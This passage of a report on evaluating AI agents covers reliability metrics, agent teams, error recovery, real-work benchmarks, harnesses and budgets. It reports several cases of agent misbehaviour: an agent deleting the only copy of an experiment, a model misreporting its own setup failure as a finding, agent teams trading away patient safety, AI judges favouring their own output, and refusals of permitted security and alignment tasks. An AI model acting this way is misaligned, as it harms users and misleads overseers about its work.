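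| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | Broken rules and their consequences | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

Each robustness measure compares accuracy under changed conditions with baseline accuracy, $\text{Acc}_0$:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0}, 1\right) \qquad R_{\text{env}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{env}}}{\text{Acc}_0}, 1\right) \qquad R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{prompt}}}{\text{Acc}_0}, 1\right)$$

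An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after the prompts are reworded has a prompt robustness of 0.9, the ratio of the two rates. An agent that falls from 20% to 18% gets the same score. The ratio also compares only averages. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its robustness is 1, even though 20 results have changed.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The team kept only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, so each task is worth nearly four percentage points.

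Agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The team set the models' *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero where possible. Results still varied because of small rounding differences and changes in server load. Agents in real use often run at a higher temperature and may be less consistent.

The team then changed the conditions in three ways.

- **Faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. Deliberately causing faults in this way is called *fault injection*.
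- **Formats.** The same data arrived in a different form. A flight's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and the field name "flight_number" might become "flightNumber".
- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typing errors, abbreviations and fragments of real messages.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An AI model read the record of each run and looked for broken rules.

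### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks give an agent more ways to fail. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

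Most models scored close to the maximum for faults and changed formats, but the fault test was mild. In the code outline that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, and successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, respectively. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls end in a lasting fault. An agent that makes ten calls would meet no lasting fault in about 81% of its runs. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent copes with a tool that stays broken. The researchers also note that their format changes cover only a small part of what happens in practice, where a company may replace a whole database.

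Rewording caused more trouble. Most leading models handled it well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misunderstandings do less damage on τ-bench because it permits few actions, while on GAIA an agent may start an entirely different web search.

Paraphrases can also change how hard a task is. For example, one question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A paraphrase of it names Paris, which saves the agent a step. A paraphrase that dropped a detail would make the task harder, and if the agent then failed, the failure would look like a lack of robustness.

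*Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but agents generally remained overconfident on τ-bench. *Discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

An agent that is 70% confident about every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings would not help a reviewer decide which results to check. Discrimination, or how well the ratings separate correct results from incorrect ones, is therefore more useful than calibration for a company that wants to review only doubtful work.

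The newest models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, and most remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another harness could give quite different reliability scores, and that the AI model that judged safety may be unreliable.

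### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Safety is scored separately, as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions and does catastrophic harm in one run out of a hundred. If catastrophic harm has the maximum severity of 1, the agent's safety score is 0.99. Including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.85, even though no airline or bank could accept such an agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a requirement that an agent has to meet regardless of its other scores.

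They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work before it takes effect. An inconsistent coding assistant may only be annoying if a developer reads each suggestion, which helps explain why such assistants spread before they were very reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

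### Will capable agents be reliable anyway?

Some people may object that measuring reliability separately is pointless because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that solved every task, for example, would be perfectly consistent and could be fully confident every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that evaluators keep making harder tests as models improve. Agents with equal accuracy below 100% can differ greatly, as the specialist and the generalist do.

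A newer result supports the objection more strongly than their own data do. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the root cause of faults, running each case three times with a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. On these tasks, Sol's main advantage was consistency. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from between 32% and 36% with Luna to 7% or 8% with Sol. The share solved every time must therefore have risen by at least 26 points.

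Greater capability can bring consistency, but it did not do so dependably across the 15 models in the Princeton study. A company that switches to a stronger model may well get steadier results, and it can check by repeating a sample of its own tasks. Relying on a single run is also risky. With Luna, the weaker model, the coding agent Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases on its three passes, a range wide enough to reverse a comparison with another agent.

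### When a team of agents does the work

Dividing a task among several agents also changes the conditions, even if the model stays the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times.

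In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how far to fall short of each.

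Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

The models ranked differently in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Neither a model's solo results nor its team results on another task would have predicted how safely it worked in a team.

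Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer had one part to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had found it.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested, discovered and tried to fix the problem, the gap was 4 points. This association does not prove that differences in these behaviours caused the gap. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained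 part of the gap for only one model.

Giving agents a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one programmer responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file. This brought teams close to the single agents on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task.

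A workflow with several reviewing agents may still have no effective check on the finished product. Its owner can find out by testing the agents' combined result and checking the logs to see whether any agent ran the whole system before handing it over.

### Recovery from errors in long runs

Longer runs give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so its robustness depends more on whether it can recover. *Beyond pass@1*, which covers 23,392 runs, reports that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks become longer and more complex.

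Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs from software, command-line and scientific benchmarks. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence available and led away from a solution. In software tasks, about 3% of steps that followed a correct step were mistakes. At that rate, a run of 28 steps, the average for these tasks, would have a 43% chance of containing no mistakes.

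After a wrong step, the next step was also wrong 40% of the time in software tasks and 58% of the time in command-line tasks. Across all three fields, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, they never noticed their first mistake.

Having a way to check a repair mattered more than noticing the mistake. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of those tasks, because tests exposed the error and confirmed the fix. Agents working on the command line usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they got less useful feedback. This is a reason for workflow owners to let agents run the tests while they work, as well as using the tests afterwards to decide whether to accept the result.

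Agents correct many smaller errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. In one, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and later returned to the airline's page. Agents corrected 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors, typically within two or three steps, though the slowest correction took 78. These rates can't be compared with the 30.5% above, because Duan and colleagues measured whether the agent corrected the particular error, while Rahman and colleagues measured whether it solved the whole task.

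| Errors the agent corrected during the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Correcting some errors was no better than correcting none, so a count of corrections would be a poor measure of recovery. Harder tasks may also produce more errors and make them harder to correct, which would partly explain the difference between the first row and the others. The models were older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a newer test that placed agents in 2,250 desktop situations where something had already gone wrong. The agents recognised the problem at most 44% of the time, which may be a less encouraging result for unaided recovery.

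If agents fix most correctable errors within a few steps, a person who intervenes immediately will often interrupt a fix the agent would have made alone. Duan and colleagues built a system that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. The system outperformed the alternatives they tried, but they have not tested whether acting on its predictions leads to more completed tasks.

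Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes to robustness. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern of failure under four harnesses and concluded that recovery depends on the task and its feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that success increasingly depends on the harness, including how it catches failures. These views are compatible if a harness can improve the feedback or give the agent a way to recover.

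*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach. The system periodically saves the agent's context together with its working environment. When a run goes wrong, the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates with several models and harnesses.

Rewinding undoes only changes inside the environment the system controls, so it cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. A run can also be scored as a success even though the agent caused permanent damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Two new benchmarks, UndoBench and LIMBO, address this problem by comparing each recovery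 with a record of the effects the agent has already caused.

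## Do results on real work agree with benchmark scores?

Pass rates and robustness scores usually come from tasks designed to be easy to grade. Much paid work is harder to grade. A research report has no hidden test suite, and a client may reject a design that meets every line of the brief. When models are tested on complete pieces of such work, the results broadly match benchmarks in separating strong models from weak ones, but not in how they rank the leading models. Even a model that tops the benchmarks may not finish a single task to a standard that the people using the result would accept.

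### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI publishes benchmark scores and results on real work for the same models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch tests models on tasks its staff do regularly and judges the results by the standard it expects of its employees.

The reports grew out of a smaller experiment. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, trying them with AI, and repeating the test as models improve. Its author, Anson Ho, tried this with tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

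In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the larger test that followed in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

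In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders score AI systems' work by hand against a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, and Epoch would be content to automate a task at a score of 100%. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November, including new versions of both leaders. None of the models met the employee standard on any task.

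| Round | Model | Average rubric score | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 166 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 169 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | 174 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the 174 was a record for the index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch changed its method for calculating the index on 4 November, so it is safest to compare scores in the ECI column within a round. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead on the index and level on Epoch's work tasks in October, while its successor was roughly level on the index and 17 points behind on the work tasks in November. OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but Epoch did not find outputs of that standard on its own tasks.

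The mismatch may arise because an overall index can offset a weakness in one field with a strength in another. Lee broke the index down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch's tasks include building data tools and designing charts, where a lead in mathematics may not help much. It is unclear whether this explains a gap as wide as 17 points.

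### How a model can score 82% and finish nothing

Fable 5.2 could have averaged 82% and still failed every task, because Epoch would hand over a task only if the model met all its requirements. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. With an 82% chance per item, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time. With a 65% chance, it would do so about once in 5,500 attempts. It would need about a 97% chance per item to have an even chance of meeting all 20.

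The calculation shows how two models can differ widely in quality and still look identical to a company that counts only finished tasks. It is a simplification, since real rubric items are not independent and some are much harder than others.

The rubric score also doesn't show how much work remains. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation in time or difficulty, since a model may meet mostly the easier items. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and two AI drafts both score 82%. The first takes an editor two hours to check and one hour to correct its labels and sources, which saves seven hours. The second also takes two hours to check, but its main experiment is wrong and takes nine hours to redo, so the report takes 11 hours, one more than without AI.

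GPT-6 Astra made the second kind of error in October. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low. In 22% of the runs, the tested model could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a false conclusion that an editor who checked only the writing would have let through.

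No model met the standard on any task, but that result depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the test will always contain only work that AI cannot yet do, however much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

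### Faults that recur

In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A month earlier, Fable 5.1 had shown a similar weakness in graphic design. Epoch gave it many examples of its house style, and the model produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

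Owen and Bye (2026) tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique.

Models also preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch's tests. This bias may be growing. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Most had disappeared or weakened, but AI judges' bias towards their own output was one of only three that had become stronger. This bias is a particular problem when a model chooses between drafts or approves its own work, since the model may discard a colleague's better version.

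AI judges can be poor substitutes for experts even when they are not comparing their own work with someone else's. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Automated evaluators, including the most advanced models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the advanced models. These results suggest that hand grading, though slow, is worth the time for work that depends on judgment.

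In Hong's November results, two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level, but neither reached an employee's. A company that already buys such analysis from contractors and has its own staff check it might accept the models' work, but one that expects finished analysis from an employee would not.

### Freelance projects, professional tasks and frontier fields

The *Remote Labor Index* comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

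*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that when the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, or six projects. Eight months later, the top rate was 16%, or about 38 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Progress on benchmarks therefore carried over to paid work, although clients would still have rejected about five projects in six.

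OpenAI's *GDPval* test takes its occupations from the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Its speed estimates cover GPT-5 and older models, so they are a poor guide to how much time GPT-6.2 Astra would save.

The research firm SemiAnalysis considers this choice of occupations a mistake. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from fields that can profitably use the most capable models. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 such fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis made the benchmark's 206 tasks with 14 specialised data companies. It sells subscriptions to its research and limits part of its GDPx analysis to subscribers, so it gains if readers consider other benchmarks inadequate.

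GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPx, the reverse of the order Epoch found. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports late-November scores of 19.3% for Astra and 16.4% for Fable. If every task counted equally and was graded pass or fail, the gap would be six tasks.

Both models lose points when safety filters block tasks in cybersecurity, biology or AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking without those three fields, and regard either version as defensible. The choice is easier for buyers, who know which tasks they need done. A security company would count the refusals because they leave its work undone, but a law firm can ignore them.

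Kan and colleagues also report that many people online rated Google's Gemini 4 Neon above GPT-6.2 Astra, although Neon came only sixth on GDPx, with 10.1%. They attribute this to how pleasant each model is to work with, and argue that most of these users don't set problems hard enough to test the best models. But many companies don't have problems that hard either. If a pleasant model needs less explanation and correction, it could save them more time than a more capable one, and a GDPx score would not reflect the time saved.

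None of these tests measures cycle time from request to acceptance, and only *GDPval* combines acceptance with both time and cost.

| Test | What counts as acceptable | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Work that meets every requirement for an employee | Not part of the score | Not part of the score |
| Remote Labor Index | Work that a reasonable client would accept | Not part of the rate | The price of the original projects, but not the cost of checking an agent's work |
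| GDPval | A version that experts prefer to a professional's | Expert's, model's and reviewer's time | Model fees and experts' pay |
| GDPx | Work that meets the task's criteria, with no partial credit in law and finance on the main ranking | Not part of the main ranking | SemiAnalysis compares scores with the cost of running the models |

Costs can differ far more than scores. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that costs on a 91-task test ranged from about $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, which has since had two successors, led the test but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A reviewer can reject an unusable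 file quickly but has to check the sources to notice a missing detail, so a better model's work may take longer to review.

### How much human work is behind a merged change?

Epoch has also studied work already accepted into the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated how long that work would have taken without AI, instead of giving models a task and grading the result.

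Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read a change's description and a sample of its code, then estimated how many hours one experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to make the change without AI. Epoch took the median of the three estimates and divided it evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on the change. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day to get a total per *contributor-day*.

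| Quarter | Contributor-days | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By these estimates, a contributor's merged work would have taken an unaided engineer at least 24 hours on about 69 of the 844 days in the last period. The 2.0% in the first period comes from only two days, so it is a weak starting point for a trend, but the rise since late 2025 is much clearer.

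The main weakness is that no engineer timed any of this work. The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for a typical change the highest time estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Their agreement on the order does not show that the estimated hours are correct, because all three could share the same error.

If the models' time estimates were all wrong by the same factor, the apparent growth would change as well as the level. For example, if every change really took twice as long as the models estimated, the days in the 12-hour column would belong in the 24-hour column. The share of such days would then have risen from 14.9% in the first period to 25.1% in the last, which is growth by a factor of 1.7 instead of the published factor of four.

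The method comes from METR's Amy Deng, who found that model estimates stayed within a factor of two to three of human ones. Epoch does not claim the same accuracy, because its models read only the code and its descriptions, while Deng's read full records of the agents' sessions. When Epoch let the models reason for longer about 20 of the changes, the median estimate moved by 10.1%. Giving them the complete code and tools for reading files made almost no further difference. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, though they could still be wrong.

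Even accurate estimates of how long the work would take by hand would overstate the time AI saves, because without AI, engineers would build less or build it differently. If an agent writes a tool that would take 40 hours by hand, but an engineer would have settled for a two-hour script, the estimate is 40 hours even though the agent saves at most two. Epoch therefore calls its figures an upper bound on time saved, which is true only if the models have not underestimated the hours.

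Dividing the hours by day adds another uncertainty. A contributor might direct agents for a week and save all the work on Friday, which would make a week's work look like one day's. The study has an advantage over most benchmarks because it counts only changes that the project accepted. But it does not record how long the contributors actually worked, what the AI cost or whether the code later failed.

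### Where the rankings agree

Benchmark scores and results on real work agree most when the differences between models are large. In Epoch's October test, models with publicly available weights struggled even on well-defined tasks. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, the best of these models were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on the general index in October and also led GDPx when it launched in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 later took the top two places on both.

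Results within one field also agree more closely than overall scores do. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results were weak in software. Its successor ranks first overall on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues still call it bad at software engineering. A company that wants an agent to write code would have learned more from the software scores than from either overall ranking.

The evidence conflicts on which of the two leading models is better. The index has them roughly level, Epoch's own work puts Fable 5.2 well ahead, and GDPx puts GPT-6.2 Astra slightly ahead. These results can all be correct, because the tests use different work and different standards. Even a high correlation between benchmarks and real work across many models might not help a buyer choose between two strong ones, because most of that correlation could come from the gap between strong and weak models.

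### What one organisation's tasks can show

One organisation's results are enough to disprove the claim that models with equal benchmark scores always do equally good work, but they don't show how large the difference would be elsewhere or which model would do better. With 11 equally weighted tasks, large differences on two or three could produce a 17-point gap, even before accounting for luck in a single attempt.

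Epoch's standard also needs a human comparison. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' October results if an employee had submitted them. But employees' first drafts often need revision too, and in METR's merge study even the human-written fixes passed review only 68% of the time. If Epoch mixed unlabelled first drafts by its staff with the models' work, the same graders could measure how far a competent person's first attempt falls short of 100%.

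Giving each model one attempt without help makes the models easier to compare but, as in METR's study, leaves out the feedback that a person doing the work would normally get. A model that scores 65% alone might produce acceptable results in an agent system where a person answers its questions and requests revisions, and the system might still save time.

Other organisations can reuse Epoch's method more safely than its results. The invented online shop, for example, could take 20 defects that its developers have already repaired and write down what an acceptable fix for each had to do. It could then give two agents the original reports and have a developer grade the fixes without knowing which agent wrote them. The developer could also record the minutes spent checking and correcting each fix, which Epoch's scores leave out.

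## Why is it hard to compare agent systems on long tasks with many tools?

The invented shop could test two agents on 20 old defects within a few days. When tasks are longer, an evaluator has fewer to choose from and pays more for each run, and the result depends on more software besides the model. Any of these factors can change which agent ranks higher.

### The harness changes the score

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts agents into abstract, game-like environments without instructions. An agent has to explore each one, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the environments. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives December's scores for three leading models.

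| Model | Harness adapted to the provider | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None given | 81.2% |

The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. An agent makes many moves in each environment, and the harness sends the model a series of separate requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations. With the standard harness, a model can therefore lose anything it worked out but did not write down.

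Other results also suggest that memory matters here. Fox and co-authors won first place in the foundation's paper competition with a system that records everything the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness in September. Its successor therefore gained less than 8 points from the newer model and nearly 30 from the adapted harness.

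Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that builds on OpenAI's models can use the features behind the adapter, so 100% is closer to what it would get. Someone comparing the models themselves needs one harness for all of them, although that harness may still suit one model better than another. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead on the standard harness could come from better reasoning or from better notes.

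Readers can easily confuse standard scores with scores obtained using the adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which is the result with the adapter. Anyone comparing that figure with a rival's standard score would be comparing harnesses as much as models.

Before the main test, METR's staff try each model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable harness for it and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. This gives each model a good chance of performing as well as it can, but two models' time horizons may come from different harnesses, and a few more days of adjustment might have raised one of them.

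Sometimes a company changes the model and the harness together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with an updated Codex harness, completes tasks on the web benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product. If the new harness alone made task completion 1.4 times as fast, the model would account for a further speedup of about 1.36 times, and a company that used Astra in its own harness might get only that smaller speedup. An evaluator can separate the two effects by running both models in both harnesses.

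### Budgets of tokens, time and money

An agent can often do better with more time or more *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Two agents' scores are hard to compare unless both had the same budget, and it isn't obvious which kind of budget to hold equal.

The same model could look better or worse depending on whether a benchmark limits time or spending. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 at two speeds. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the normal price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For twice that price, the model runs 2.5 times as fast. If a benchmark limits each run to one hour, the fast version can do 2.5 times as much work as the normal one, but under a spending limit it can do only half as much.

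Models also have effort settings, which control how much they reason before they act. GPT-6 Astra's tests on ARC-AGI-3 cost less at higher effort settings, which a buyer might not expect. ARC Prize lists the score and total cost of each test, and the costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
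|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With more effort, Astra solved the environments in fewer moves, so it made fewer requests and used fewer tokens overall. Its worst result in the table was also the most expensive. A $20,000 spending limit would have cut short every test with the standard harness and none with the adapted one, widening the gap between them further.

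Buyers can see this when a cost is printed beside each score, but not when systems are ranked by score alone. OpenAI also reports simulated running times for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If an evaluator had stopped every run after 45 minutes, Sol would probably have failed many tasks it could otherwise finish, and the gap would have been much larger than 7 points.

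METR limits tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. This check is worth copying because an agent that ran out of budget might succeed with a larger one, whereas an agent that stopped early with a wrong answer may need a better model. Evaluators can help readers tell these cases apart by reporting how many runs hit the limit.

For a company, the right spending limit is the most it would pay per attempt in practice. If it would never spend more than $5 on an attempt at a fix, it gains nothing from learning which agent is best at $50.

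### Tools, websites and data change between runs

Suppose the shop tests one agent on Monday and another on Thursday. On Wednesday, a new version of a software library breaks two of the shop's tests, so the second agent faces harder tasks. An agent that uses many tools encounters more such changes, and the evaluator may not notice them because the task names stay the same.

A test can also become invalid if newer models have already learned the answer. Owen and Bye based their test of originality on a single technique from a paper the models had never seen. That paper is public, so a future model may learn the technique in training. To test later models fairly, the researchers would need a different technique, which might be easier or harder to match.

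The same model may run differently depending on which company hosts it. Several companies can host a model whose weights are public, so METR has to find one that runs it correctly and consistently before starting a test.

In January 2026, METR replaced its original collection of tasks with a larger one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) calls the new collection an improvement, but acknowledges a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Horizons from the old and new collections therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even for a single model.

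Technical faults also slow down testing. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a model should take about a day, but its staff often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

An agent's score depends partly on which runs the evaluator restarts. Suppose an agent would succeed on 60% of tasks, but a server fault stops one run in ten. The agent scores 54% if the evaluator counts those runs as failures and 60% if the evaluator repeats them. But if the evaluator also repeats failures that only look like server faults, the agent gets a second chance at tasks it failed. Evaluators can avoid favouring one agent by writing the restart rule before the test and applying it without knowing which agent produced each run.

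Evaluators can reduce the other changes by giving agents saved copies of websites and databases, but a saved copy may not respond to everything an agent tries, which makes the test less like real work. They can also run both agents on each task at about the same time. The websites may still change, but both agents face nearly the same changes.

### Long tasks are few and costly

With a small number of tasks, luck can easily decide which agent appears better. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 tasks, a separate random selection for each, and each succeeds on about 60%. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their success rates is

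$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.19$$

Each fraction is the variance of one agent's measured success rate. The variances add because luck affects both results, and the factor 1.96 covers 95% of a normal distribution. Two equally good agents could therefore differ by up to about 19 percentage points in 95% of such comparisons.

The margin is smaller if both agents attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard task then counts against both, so it does not make one look worse. For example, their results on 50 shared tasks might be:

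| | Agent B succeeds | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds | 25 | 7 |
| Agent A fails | 3 | 15 |

Agent A succeeds on 64% of the tasks and Agent B on 56%, a difference of 8 points. Only the ten tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. If $u$ is the share of such tasks, $\Delta$ the difference in success rates and $n$ the number of tasks, the margin is

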